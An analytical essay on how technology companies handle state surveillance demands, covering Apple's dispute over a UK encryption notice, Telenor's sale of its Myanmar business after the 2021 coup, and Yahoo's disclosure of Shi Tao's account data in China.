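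In a democracy a company can at least ask a judge to apply the tests, most easily if the surveillance law itself contains them, as a Canadian Senate committee proposed. Principle 24 offers some help in deciding what to do while the case is going on. When a company can't deal with every harm at once, it should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to repair. If the company wins, it can delete stored metadata, though it can't undo what the police have already learned from it. It can't repair the damage if hackers have used a weakness that it built into its product for everyone. So it is reasonable to keep some metadata under protest while the court decides, provided the police need a judge's approval to see it. A company ordered to weaken its encryption should refuse, or withdraw the feature, before it builds anything.

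## Apple in the United Kingdom and whether access can be kept inside one country

When the British government ordered Apple to keep encrypted customer data accessible under a warrant, Apple withdrew a security feature from the United Kingdom and challenged the order in court. The case also affects users outside Britain, because people in Britain share files with them and Apple runs one cloud service for nearly all its users. A company that complies with such an order in one country may make its users elsewhere less safe, and it may owe them something for that.

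### What British customers lost

Advanced Data Protection, the optional setting at the centre of the dispute, replaces most of the iCloud keys that Apple holds by default with keys kept on the customer's devices. According to Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, the customer's phone permanently deletes the old keys from Apple's hardware and then makes the new ones. Apple can no longer read the data that the new keys protect, or recover it if the customer loses both the devices and the means of recovery.

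Since February 2025, British customers who had not already turned on Apple's Advanced Data Protection have been unable to do so. Apple lists ten kinds of data that they can no longer protect with end-to-end encryption: device backups, iCloud Drive files, photos, notes, reminders, Safari bookmarks, Siri shortcuts, voice memos, Wallet passes and Freeform boards. Saved passwords, health data, iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

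The loss of protection for backups is probably the most serious, because Apple can use a default backup to unlock the customer's stored messages. A British customer can still prevent this for future messages by turning iCloud Backup off, which makes the phone create a new key that Apple doesn't hold, but the customer has to back up the phone some other way.

### From the first notice to the tribunal's judgment

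A technical capability notice obliges a company to keep the ability to help when officials later bring a warrant, which can include removing encryption that the company applied (Keenan and Basri, 2026, *The Ticker Tape*). The notice doesn't itself authorise anyone to read data. A company that objects can ask the Home Secretary for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases.

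The public learned about Apple's notice on 7 February 2025, when the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had issued it in January and that it required a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. The article predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain, but said this would not meet the demand for access in other countries. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain within three weeks. Privacy International notes that Apple had warned Parliament in 2024 that such notices could force companies to take security features away from British users. The judges summarised the newspaper's reporting in their April 2025 judgment without saying whether it was accurate.

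American officials objected in public. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that making Apple create a backdoor to Americans' data would be "a clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump said, "We told them you can't do this," and compared the demand to what one hears about China. The British government tried to keep Apple's legal challenge secret and asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. The judges refused, and in April 2025 they named the parties.

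On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to American citizens' data. Eight days later the tribunal issued a document that still described worldwide obligations. The document set out "assumed facts", which let judges hear legal arguments in public without confirming anything secret. The tribunal had told the government to settle these facts with Apple. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, the assumed notice covered all iCloud users, including those who had never turned on Advanced Data Protection, and required Apple to remove electronic protection where practicable. The notice did not allow bulk surveillance, and officials would still need a warrant for a particular target, or for several targets in a single investigation.

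The Financial Times reported on 1 October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users. Five days later, with both sides' agreement, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan suggested at the time, in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, that Apple might have thought it was unlikely to defeat a notice limited to Britain. Apple nevertheless filed a new claim in July 2026, and Hajdari's *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* reports that it is contesting the narrower notice.

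In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, accepted the government's refusal to confirm or deny that the notice existed (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal did not accept it, and on 19 November 2026 Carmichael and colleagues confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court had ever confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

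The government offered little evidence for secrecy. Its witness said that officials had investigated the leaks and identified no government source, but gave no details (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). It also produced no assessment showing that naming Apple in April 2025 had done any damage. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind the newspaper stories (anoni.net community, *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). They also said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew of the order (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026).

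The judges accepted that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security, so its terms remain secret. Accounts of the first notice's worldwide scope, the second's narrower scope and the effect of American pressure rely on newspaper reports, statements by American officials, and facts that the tribunal only assumed. The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing on that in the first half of 2027. Apple had not restored the feature in Britain when *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026) discussed the ruling on 3 December.

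### Whether withdrawing the feature satisfies the notice

Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will, but Martin writes that it appears to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. That is true for new British customers, because Apple holds the keys to their backups and photos and can hand over the contents when officials bring a warrant. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had been helping the police for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

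But the withdrawal doesn't open the account of a customer in Brazil who uses Advanced Data Protection, so it can't fully satisfy a worldwide notice. It doesn't open every British account either. Only a customer's own trusted devices can change the setting, so Apple could not switch it off for people who already had it. Apple told them that they would eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep using iCloud, but in November 2026, 21 months later, it had still not set a deadline. A suspect who turned it on in 2024 can therefore still keep his photos out of reach of a warrant served on Apple. The blog post *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (MacAnorak, 2026) describes two people with identical iPhones, one of whom has the protection while the other can't get it.

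If it had to, Apple could probably go further and turn the setting off without asking customers, by updating the software it writes for those trusted devices. But Apple tells customers that only they can change the setting, and such an update would show them that this promise had always depended on Apple's restraint.

A notice also limits what a company can offer in future. While Apple has a duty to keep access, restoring the feature for British users would breach that duty. In its new claim, according to the anoni.net community's summary, Apple questions whether the Investigatory Powers Act can be used to regulate a company's security or privacy services. Apple also argues that the notice may interfere with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. Computer Weekly expected the government to argue in the first case that it only wanted to maintain powers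 it had before Apple extended its encryption, and that a judicial commissioner would have to approve the warrant for each target.

If Apple wins its argument about the Act, the government could still demand data that Apple can read, but it could not stop Apple from offering storage that Apple can't read. If Apple loses, ministers could in effect decide which encrypted services a company subject to a notice may offer in Britain.

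### Whether access can stop at a border

Apple can restrict Advanced Data Protection by account region and country settings, as Hajdari notes. It returned British customers to the default protection that customers elsewhere have. It announced no new way into anyone's account, and Advanced Data Protection works in Brazil as it did before. These actions do not fit the claim by EFF, an American digital rights group, that "breaking end-to-end encryption for one country breaks it for everyone". Nor do they fit the argument that a notice limited to Britain is as dangerous for Americans as the earlier notice, which ACT, a trade association that Apple helps to fund, makes in *The UK's Revised Encryption Backdoor Demand Still Threatens U.S. Privacy and Security* (2025).

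The claims are much more convincing against hidden access, where Apple would let a British customer believe the setting was on while it secretly obtained the keys. Apple's devices already send it keys when a customer turns the setting off, and for an hour after a customer approves a sign-in to the iCloud website. In both cases the customer has to act on a trusted device. A hidden system would have to send the keys without the customer's involvement, and would need some check that allowed this only for British accounts. If every iPhone carried the code, a hacker or a dishonest employee who got round the check could use it against a journalist in Brazil. Apple could write separate software for Britain, but people take their phones abroad and move between countries.

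FIPR distinguishes between a master key held by a government, a deliberate flaw in the mathematics, and a capability that the provider keeps for answering orders. A technical capability notice requires the third. FIPR argues that the company's staff then become the weakest link, because criminals can threaten them and any government can send them a legal order. Legal orders are the harder problem for confining access to Britain. Even if the software only unlocked British accounts, the precedent argument for leaving would apply, because a Brazilian court could order Apple to change the software.

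Apple already receives such orders for customers who use the default setting, and few people say default storage endangers everyone. A hidden system would extend that risk to customers who chose the stronger setting to avoid it.

Officials would also have to define a British user. Computer Weekly described the second notice as covering British citizens, while other reports said British or UK users. Privacy International asks whether it means citizens anywhere, accounts first registered in Britain, or anyone connected to the internet from inside the country. If it depends on citizenship, Apple would need to know every customer's nationality. If it depends on account region, a Brazilian student in Leeds would keep her protection, but so would a drug dealer who registered his account abroad. If it depends on location, a tourist's account would become accessible on arrival. Broadening the definition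 to stop criminals from evading it would expose people who have nothing to do with Britain.

In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, whose case law British courts must take into account, ruled on a Russian order requiring the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of particular users. The court accepted that Telegram could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everybody, and it found the requirement disproportionate. Apple, however, can withdraw an optional storage feature from one country without changing it elsewhere. The ruling therefore helps Apple more against an order for hidden access than against one it can meet by withdrawing the feature. Canada's lawful access bill raises a similar dispute over whether access meant for a few people counts as a systemic vulnerability.

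Police could instead limit access to one person by hacking a suspect's device. FIPR points out that the Investigatory Powers Act already allows this, and that police did it to encrypted EncroChat handsets in Operation Venetic. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* quotes a 2018 warning from two senior specialists at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that hacking conflicts with demands for governments to disclose every security flaw they find. A flaw that an agency keeps secret to hack one British suspect exposes people in other countries too. Even so, hacking is harder to use on large numbers of people, and it doesn't require a company to mislead its customers.

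### Interception systems that intruders used

Outsiders have already misused the access systems in phone networks. In 2003 the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson upgraded the software in Vodafone's Greek exchanges to a version that included interception functions. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators use to set up and record taps. By August 2004 intruders had installed hidden code that switched the functions on. Until March 2005 the code copied calls on more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's, to prepaid mobiles.

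Vodafone's engineers did not notice the taps because they lacked the program that would have shown them. Ericsson found the code only after some text messages failed to arrive. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in 2007, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

The American case is more recent and much larger. Matthew Hatfield described it to Canadian MPs as a break-in through interception points, but the official account is a little different. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that hackers linked to China had stolen call records from several phone companies. The agencies said the hackers had also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.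 In August 2025 American and allied agencies reported that the group, known as Salt Typhoon, usually got in through known flaws in routers and other network equipment.

The hackers reached the interception systems but may not have got in through them. The damage was still serious, because a foreign intelligence service that learns whom the police are tapping can warn its own agents. In December 2024 CISA advised likely targets, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

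Both cases are good evidence that intruders will look for an access system and sometimes take it over, even in a democracy that requires warrants. They are weaker evidence that access can't be kept inside one country. The Greek intruders heard people abroad who rang the tapped phones, but no one has reported that they got into Vodafone's networks in other countries. National phone networks run on separate equipment, whereas an iPhone in Leeds runs almost the same software as one in São Paulo, so a weakness hidden in that software could spread further than the Greek one did.

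### A folder shared between two countries

Suppose a nurse in Manchester shares an iCloud Drive folder of hospital records with a journalist in São Paulo who has turned on Advanced Data Protection. Apple keeps a shared folder end-to-end encrypted only if every participant has the setting on.

If the nurse turned on Advanced Data Protection before February 2025, Apple can't read the files. It can still see that the two accounts share a folder, and it may hold the folder's title and a small preview image. It also holds a checksum for each file, a number calculated from the file's contents. If the hospital gave the police a copy of a leaked report, they could calculate its checksum and, with a warrant for Apple's records, find out whether the same file was in the folder.

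If the journalist's source missed the deadline, Apple holds the keys to the shared folder. A British warrant for her data can reach everything in it, including interview notes the journalist added, but not his backups and private notes. Part of his work is exposed because of where his source lives, though he never agreed to the weaker protection.

The risk falls on different people under each response Apple could make.

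| Apple's response | The nurse | The journalist | People abroad who share nothing with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access to accounts worldwide | Officials with a warrant can read her files, and she believes they can't | They can reach his whole account, including Brazilian sources | They face the same risk |
| Hidden access to British accounts only | The same as above | They can reach the shared folder, and the rest of his account if the limit fails | They are safe as long as the limit holds |
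| Removing Advanced Data Protection in Britain | She loses the protection and can find this out | Officials can reach the shared folder | Nothing changes |
| Closing iCloud in Britain | She has to move her files, perhaps to a weaker service | He loses the shared folder, and his risk depends on what they use next | Nothing changes |

Closing iCloud in Britain would help the pair if they moved to Signal, which encrypts files end to end, but harm them if they started sending attachments by ordinary email. It would be worse for her if Apple withdrew completely and stopped updating the software on British iPhones. Her phone would gradually become easier to hack, and a hacker who controls a phone can read files that no cloud service could.

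Removing the feature mostly harms people in Britain, but it also affects people abroad who share files with them. If twenty researchers share a folder and one of them is in Britain and can't turn the setting on, the whole folder loses end-to-end encryption. The others can get it back by starting a new folder without that person. People who handle sensitive material may therefore begin to leave out colleagues in Britain, a harm that would not appear in warrant statistics. The effect on people abroad is limited, though, because the setting is optional, and a folder whose members never turned it on had no end-to-end encryption to lose.

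### What Apple owes users in different countries

One view is that a company owes the same protection to all its users. A nurse in Britain needs privacy as much as a nurse in Oslo does, and both buy the same phone. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should also respect rights wherever they operate. But if equal protection means identical features, Apple could provide it by removing Advanced Data Protection from everyone, which would help nobody, or by leaving Britain, which might make the British nurse worse off.

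It makes more sense to ask the company to weigh a harm equally, whoever suffers it. British customers lost a valuable protection, but Apple told them, and they can keep sensitive files elsewhere. Hidden access would expose people without warning, possibly in many countries, and some of them live under governments that jail journalists. By this standard of equality, removing the feature was better than building hidden access, even though it treated British customers differently.

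Defenders of local law think Apple owes British users whatever protection British law allows. After the November ruling, the government's spokesperson said that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Companies already treat users differently by country, since European law gives people data rights that many others lack.

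This view does not deal well with people abroad, such as the journalist, who have no vote in Britain. Data-sharing rules between Britain and the United States forbid each country from intentionally targeting the other's citizens, according to The Record, but that protection does not cover him because he is Brazilian. If American pressure did narrow the notice, he benefited from a dispute over other people's rights. The view also lets the most repressive governments set the standard for their own populations. Apple's storage of Chinese customers' iCloud data in China is a far-reaching example.

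Nobody yet knows what British law allows, either. If the Act doesn't let ministers decide which security services a company may offer, British users were entitled to Advanced Data Protection all along. A company that follows local law should therefore want a court to rule on the question rather than treat the Home Office's reading as final.

The two views are easier to reconcile if Apple's duty not to harm people is separate from its duty to provide a service. Apple owes everyone the same honesty, and it shouldn't build a tool into one person's phone that others could use against someone else. Its other services can vary with local law, as long as customers know what they are getting. By that standard, Apple was right to remove the feature openly, but it should do more for people like the journalist. A general rule on a support page is easy to miss, so he needs a plain warning when he opens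 the nurse's folder that Apple can read what he puts there.

Apple should also leave existing British users' protection in place until the tribunal rules. When users turn the setting off, their devices upload the keys to Apple, and a later victory in court could not undo anything officials had read in the meantime. Waiting could let a child abuser who turned the setting on early keep his photos out of reach for another year, though the police can still seize or hack his phone.

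## Telenor in Myanmar and the users a departing company leaves behind

Apple kept its British customers when it removed an optional setting, but a phone operator that leaves a country usually passes its customers and their records to someone else. After the army seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021, Telenor decided within months that it couldn't stay without helping the new regime listen to calls, and it agreed to sell its business there for $105 million. The buyers got the records of about 18 million customers. Norwegian police and courts are now dealing with what happened to some of those people.

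### Entry into Myanmar

Myanmar dissolved its military junta in 2011 and began to open its economy. Telenor won a 15-year national mobile licence and signed it in January 2014, according to The Nordic Page's *Telenor Group Will Build Mobile Network in Myanmar* (2014). Its network launched that September and covered 90 percent of the population within five years, according to TeleGeography's *Myanmar Mobile Meltdown*. The Norwegian government, which owns about 54 percent of Telenor, encouraged Norwegian companies to invest in Myanmar.

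The fullest public account of what followed is the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025). The contact point hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, a voluntary code agreed by governments. It credits Telenor with treating live interception as a serious risk from the start and lobbying for legal limits on it.

But the army had never given up real power. In 2017 its attacks drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that the Rohingya had suffered genocide, as Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar* reported. Telenor still had no plan for a return to full military rule. It had bought, installed, tested and readied the interception equipment the authorities wanted, although it considered switching it on a "red line". From 2018, European and Norwegian sanctions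 covered such equipment in Myanmar. In January 2021 the consultancy Article One warned Telenor that the authorities' demands had become more severe over the past year. The coup came before Telenor could act on the warning.

### What the junta demanded

The authorities sent Telenor nine requests for customers' past records in 2014, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021. Telenor met 86 percent of such requests in 2019 and 96 percent in 2021. It has admitted that it never refused the junta, so the few it didn't meet in 2021 presumably date from January, before the coup.

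The requests covered names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and last known locations, according to Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026), in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. One request could name several people. NRK found that Telenor had handed over data on about 1,300 customers after the coup, and that nearly 500 of them risked arrest as a result. Telenor did not dispute the figures when the contact point asked it about NRK's reports. Hasselgård and Nordahl report that internal documents show Telenor knew it was putting customers' lives in danger.

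Early in the crisis, Telenor (2021) said publicly that it assessed every order for legal basis, necessity, proportionality and effect on human rights. On 14 February it stopped publishing the orders, after learning that disclosure could have serious consequences for its staff. The public could then no longer see the orders or check whether Telenor applied its own tests.

The junta pressed Telenor to switch on equipment for live interception. Telenor refused, and in September 2021 it said this demand was why it couldn't stay. Activating the equipment would have breached sanctions, partly because it needed software updates that the sanctions prohibited. The refusal protected customers' conversations, but the junta could still learn whom people had called and where they had been.

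### The sale and the buyer

On 8 July 2021, Telenor announced the sale of its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. Telenor (2021) said that conditions in the country had ruled out an ordinary sales process. It had considered returning its licence, switching off the network at once, or selling. It argued that a sale would keep 18 million people connected, protect its employees' jobs and preserve an operator independent of the army. That independence mattered because the state owned one of the other three operators and the army owned another, as Wallace and Robinson (2021) reported in *Telenor quits Myanmar as regime pressures telco operators*. The third was Ooredoo, a foreign company from Qatar.

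By November 2021 Telenor knew that the junta would probably approve the sale only if a local company took a majority stake. The local partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, which *Telenor's Exit from Myanmar* (Tønnesson, 2022) describes as a group known mainly for trading petroleum. The group also had close ties to the junta. Telenor checked its background, including human rights and sanctions issues, but never spoke to it. After the checks, Telenor still believed it had to sell, and it completed the sale on 25 March 2022.

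The new owners received the customer records and the interception equipment. Telenor's contract with M1 contained no specific human rights terms, though M1 said orally that it wanted to continue Telenor's work on human rights. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that M1's executive director called civil society's human rights concerns about the sale "completely irrelevant".

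### What happened to customers

The best-known victim is Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament. The junta jailed him a few weeks after Telenor handed over his records, according to Hasselgård and Nordahl, and hanged him in 2022. His widow, the artist Thazin Nyunt Aung, is now one of the people suing Telenor.

It is hard to prove that Telenor's data led to his arrest or anyone else's. The contact point did not examine individual cases, and it noted that many companies held data that could help the army identify people. It thought it probable that Telenor's records could have been "part of a puzzle". But the junta asked for records on particular people, which suggests it expected them to be useful. NRK's documents and the junta's own files may eventually settle the question in some cases.

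Less is known about what the new owners did with the data. An expert study that Telenor funded as part of the complaint process concluded in 2024 that people should assume live interception was active on all four mobile networks. Although this is a cautious assumption rather than an observation, it suggests that Telenor's refusal to switch on the equipment protected its customers only until it left.

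The criminal case and the main lawsuit mostly concern data that Telenor handed over during the nearly 14 months between the coup and the sale. Telenor had published its human rights tests and meant to limit harm, but the junta still got those records. The case is therefore weak support for the argument that users are safer when a conscientious operator stays. The sale then exposed far more people, since the junta had asked about roughly one customer in 14,000 and the new owners received records on every customer.

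### The complaint and the court cases

In July 2021 the Dutch research group SOMO complained to the contact point on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar, whose names it kept secret for their safety. In December SOMO asked for assurance that Telenor would not transfer customer data while the case was open. Telenor had asked to postpone formal mediation because of the risk to its staff, and mediation began only in June 2022, by which time the buyers already had the data.

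In the mediation, both sides agreed that every option Telenor had considered carried severe risks for customers and for its 734 employees in Myanmar. Telenor agreed to fund the study and to explore a relief scheme for people whose data put them in danger. The talks broke down in 2024 over what the scheme should do. The complainants wanted $180 million, or $10 per customer, for purposes such as emergency grants and safer means of communication. This sum was more than Telenor had received for the whole business. Telenor thought the scheme should only teach people about digital risks.

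On 11 December 2025 the contact point concluded that Telenor's checks on human rights risks did not match the severity of the danger. It criticised Telenor for always putting its employees first, for not reassessing the sale once it knew a local company would take control, and for asking too little of M1. It recommended that Telenor help set up and pay for the relief scheme, but it can't order compensation and its findings have no direct legal force.

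The Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, filed a class action in Norway on 8 April 2026. It seeks about 100,000 kroner for each of at least 1,253 customers, about 125 million kroner in total. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the group alleges that Telenor knew the data could be used for repression and sometimes explicitly recommended compliance. On 17 September the district court in Asker and Bærum allowed the class action to proceed, without ruling on whether Telenor is liable. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) explains that customers belong to the class unless they opt out. This helps people still in Myanmar, who might be in danger if they had to come forward to join. Telenor has appealed, arguing that the case doesn't meet the legal conditions for a class action.

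Two days before that ruling, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters and charged the company with complicity in crimes against humanity. In Norway, such a charge names a suspect during an investigation, and prosecutors decide later whether to indict. The security police also charged Telenor with breaching sanctions because it sold the interception equipment with the business without the foreign ministry's approval, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor had earlier cited sanctions as a reason not to switch the equipment on. Police have charged no individuals. A lawyer interviewed by Seglsten (2026) in *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år* thinks the investigation could take years.

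The Norwegian state is also under scrutiny as Telenor's main owner. A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry in December 2025, after the government refused to release its discussions with Telenor about the exit. In October 2026 a customer filed a complaint against Norway with the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks whether the country follows European rules. He said Norway had failed to protect his data in the sale, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026).

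### Employees or customers first

Telenor's main defence is that its employees risked prison, torture or execution if the company disobeyed. It also says that local law required it to comply. It argues that the contact point missed critical facts by refusing to consider information that Telenor had to keep confidential for safety reasons.

The defence is strong for the employee who had to answer an order while soldiers controlled the street outside, but weaker for the board in Norway, which chose how much data to keep and how to prepare for an emergency. The contact point accepted that protecting staff is a core duty but doubted that the danger to them was always reason enough to forgo every measure that might have helped customers. It wanted Telenor to weigh the risks case by case.

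Telenor could have taken some measures with little or no danger to its staff. Before the coup, it could have told all customers which records it kept and for how long. It could have consulted some of the 474 organisations confidentially from abroad. It reported at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar in 2021, but the contact point received no specific information that any were with the people most at risk. Other measures, such as warning a dissident that the army had just asked for his records, would have been dangerous at any time after the coup, because officers might have guessed who had warned him if he suddenly disappeared.

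One of Telenor's own statements complicates its defence. In its document on lessons from Myanmar, the company says that it never switched on the interception equipment but that, "if employees had been threatened, it would likely have been". This implies that nobody directly threatened employees over interception during almost 14 months of refusal. Telenor may therefore have had more room to refuse than its total compliance with requests for records suggests. But sanctions kept the software needed for interception out of the country, which gave Telenor a reason to delay that didn't look like defiance, while staff asked to look up a phone number had no such excuse for refusing.

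### Four options in 2021

By the summer of 2021, each of Telenor's options put different people at risk. It could stay and switch on the interception equipment, stay and refuse, sell the business, or shut down the network and delete its data.

| Option | Customers whose past records the junta wanted | Everyone else using the network | Telenor's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and activate interception | Exposed whenever the junta asked | The junta could listen to calls and read texts as they happened | Less danger from the junta, possible prosecution abroad for breaching sanctions |
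| Stay and refuse interception | Still exposed unless Telenor also refused to hand over records | Calls stayed private until the junta forced the issue or seized the network | Danger of prison, torture or death |
| Sell | Exposed through the new owner, which held all the records | The new owner could activate interception | Jobs continued, though some former staff faced hostility over links to the military |
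| Shut down and delete the data | Protected if the deletion succeeded | Lost their phone service until they could switch, perhaps to an operator owned by the army or the state | Danger of execution for destroying data |

Staying and activating the equipment was the worst choice for customers. It would have kept a foreign owner in place, but one that supplied the junta with live calls. Refusing to activate it, as Telenor in effect did while it waited for the sale to go through, protected conversations for as long as the refusal lasted. Telenor couldn't know how long that would be, and the junta could have ended the refusal at any time by threatening staff, because Telenor's policy was to give way to such threats.

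Shutting down the network would have made it harder for people to reach hospitals, banks and each other. Telenor (2025) told the contact point that a working network let people use encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, and that many seemed to have started doing so. Customers who moved to the army's own network would have had less protection than before. A shutdown also wouldn't have protected customers' past records unless Telenor deleted them, because soldiers could have seized the servers.

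Telenor says that deletion was impossible. Its data centre stood in an area under martial law, and employees who destroyed data there could have faced execution without trial. Deletion would also have taken so long that the army would probably have discovered it before it was complete. Even if Telenor had given the command from Norway, the army could have punished anyone it could reach in Yangon. Telenor would first have had to evacuate its employees, and perhaps their families, and their sudden departure might also have alerted the army.

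Telenor was probably right that a sale was less harmful to most people than an immediate shutdown, but its case for the sale weakened once a company close to the junta was set to take control. The contact point accepted that any owner would have had to obey the junta, but it thought one with close ties to the army was more likely to help willingly. The argument that another company would do the same anyway leaves out these differences in how much help buyers volunteer and whether they try to protect anyone.

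Telenor assessed the human rights effects of abandoning the business immediately and of insolvency, and updated that assessment in November 2021. It did not give the contact point a similar assessment of its chosen sale. It could at least have compared that sale with other forms of sale, such as one that excluded old records or that Telenor could cancel if control passed to an ally of the army. The junta might have rejected such terms and left Telenor where it started, but Telenor would have found out whether they were possible before handing over 18 million people's records.

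### Why preparation has to start before entry

Critics have condemned Telenor both for leaving too fast and for cooperating too long. Khan and Wai Phyo Myint, in *Ignore human rights risks, face the consequences*, call its departure "hasty and irresponsible", while the police are investigating the data it handed over before it left. These criticisms conflict, because staying longer to consult and find a better buyer would have meant receiving more orders to hand over data. In 2021 the authorities sent about 13 requests for records a month. An operator can avoid this conflict only by doing most of the work of leaving before it has to leave.

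The UN's 2023 guidance on exit makes much the same point, but it appeared after Telenor had left. Telenor argues that planning an exit before entry wasn't a formal part of international human rights standards until 2022 or 2023, and the contact point did not decide whether the guidelines strictly required it earlier. Even so, Telenor already had reason to plan, because it had installed equipment that the government wanted switched on but Telenor had decided never to activate. A company in that position needs to know what it will do when the government orders it to activate the equipment. SOMO's *Complainants answers to final questions from NCP 31 Jan 2025* (2025) calls Telenor "woefully unprepared".

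Data matters most, because it can outlast the company's control of the network. An operator can set its systems to erase call and location records automatically as soon as the law and its billing allow. If Telenor had done this from 2014, it would have had fewer records to hand over after the coup, and no employee would have had to delete anything while soldiers were watching. But Telenor would still have held names and identity numbers, because Myanmar required customers to register their SIM cards. A legal requirement to keep records would prevent the deletion altogether, and an operator facing one should consider this before applying for a licence in a country with a violent army.

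Customers need notice early enough to act on it. The contact point found that Telenor's customer training dealt mostly with subjects such as tolerance and hate speech, and did not tell people how to protect themselves if the authorities demanded their records. Telenor replies that it raised awareness of digital skills and published reports on official requests until it had to stop. A useful notice would tell customers how many months of call and location records the company keeps, that officials can order it to hand them over, and that any new owner will get them. It need not mention a particular order. More than eight months passed between the announcement of the sale and its completion, long enough for someone who had organised protests by phone to change numbers, warn contacts or go into hiding.

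An operator should also decide in advance how to protect its staff, including who would leave first, whether their families would go with them, and which decisions managers abroad would take so that local employees can truthfully say the choice isn't theirs. Staff still need protection after the sale. Former employees in Myanmar feared reprisals for their association with Telenor, but didn't trust its hotline because the auditor who ran it still worked for the company. Telenor later offered pseudonyms, encrypted calls and meetings in Thailand, and consultants it hired found no new risks to former staff. The complainants still thought taking part would expose people's identities. Before leaving, an operator could avoid this problem by paying an independent organisation to handle former employees' reports.

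Terms that try to control the buyer after the sale are the weakest protection. A promise by M1 to respect human rights would have done little once Shwe Byain Phyu held the majority, and a court in Oslo or Beirut could hardly stop the army from demanding records in Yangon. The contact point still thought Telenor should at least have required specific policies. The most useful terms would take effect before the handover, while the seller still has something to withhold. They could require the removal of interception equipment, exclude old records from the sale, and let the seller withdraw if the buyer changes. The seller could also set aside part of the price for people the sale harms. Telenor was ready to accept a large loss on the deal, but its customers had no say in what that loss should achieve.

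### Leaving with almost no records

Signal could have left much more easily than Telenor, because it has no masts to sell, no data centre under martial law, and no history of who had talked to whom for a buyer or an army to find. If the junta blocked the app, people would lose the service but keep their old conversations on their phones.

But Signal's users still need a mobile network. A protester who sent every message through Signal in 2021 would have hidden what he wrote and whom he wrote to, but the army could still have used Telenor's records to find where he slept.

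## What companies gained and lost by staying in China

Telenor left Myanmar about a year after the army took power, while American internet companies have dealt with the Chinese government since the late 1990s. That makes China the longest test of whether staying gives a company influence or only gives the state more to demand. In 2000, supporters of normal trade relations with China argued that open markets would improve human rights there and that the internet would lead the way. At a U.S. Congress hearing about ten years later, a speaker said China had 400 million internet users, more than any other country, but the larger hopes for "genuine openness and freedom" had come to nothing.

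### Yahoo and Shi Tao's email account

Yahoo entered China in 1998. Its co-founder Jerry Yang later told Congress that the company saw a clear business opportunity there and believed technology companies could transform people's lives by giving them more information.

On the night of 20 April 2004, a journalist named Shi Tao was working late, alone, in a newspaper office in the province of Hunan. He used a Yahoo email account to send an organisation abroad his notes on a secret government directive, which restricted coverage of the coming 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo's Chinese subsidiary gave state security officers information about the account about two days later. The Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data's *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber’s Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (2007) reconstructs what happened:

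1. The State Security Bureau emailed Yahoo China to ask about the account, and Yahoo China asked for a formal order.
2. On 22 April the bureau delivered an order by hand. It concerned an investigation into "illegal disclosure of state secrets overseas".
3. Yahoo China's lawyers checked the order and decided that the law obliged the company to comply.
4. Staff retrieved the data from servers inside China. They handed over the account's registration details, its log-in records and some of its emails, and later supplied more.

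Shi had not registered the account under his own name, but according to the verdict, Yahoo's information linked it, at 11:32 that night, to a phone line at his newspaper. In April 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, relying on that information and his written confession.

Yahoo China had refused an informal request and insisted on a written order, as defenders of staying recommend. This gained Shi a day or two at most, because Chinese law let the security service issue the order without going to a judge. Refusing the order would have been much riskier. Yahoo's lawyers in China had warned that refusal could bring up to three years in prison for obstructing officials. Two experts the commissioner consulted disagreed about whether the offence covered a refusal to hand over evidence, but he accepted that Yahoo's fear of punishment was genuine. Yahoo would not show him the order,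 saying that it might itself be a state secret.

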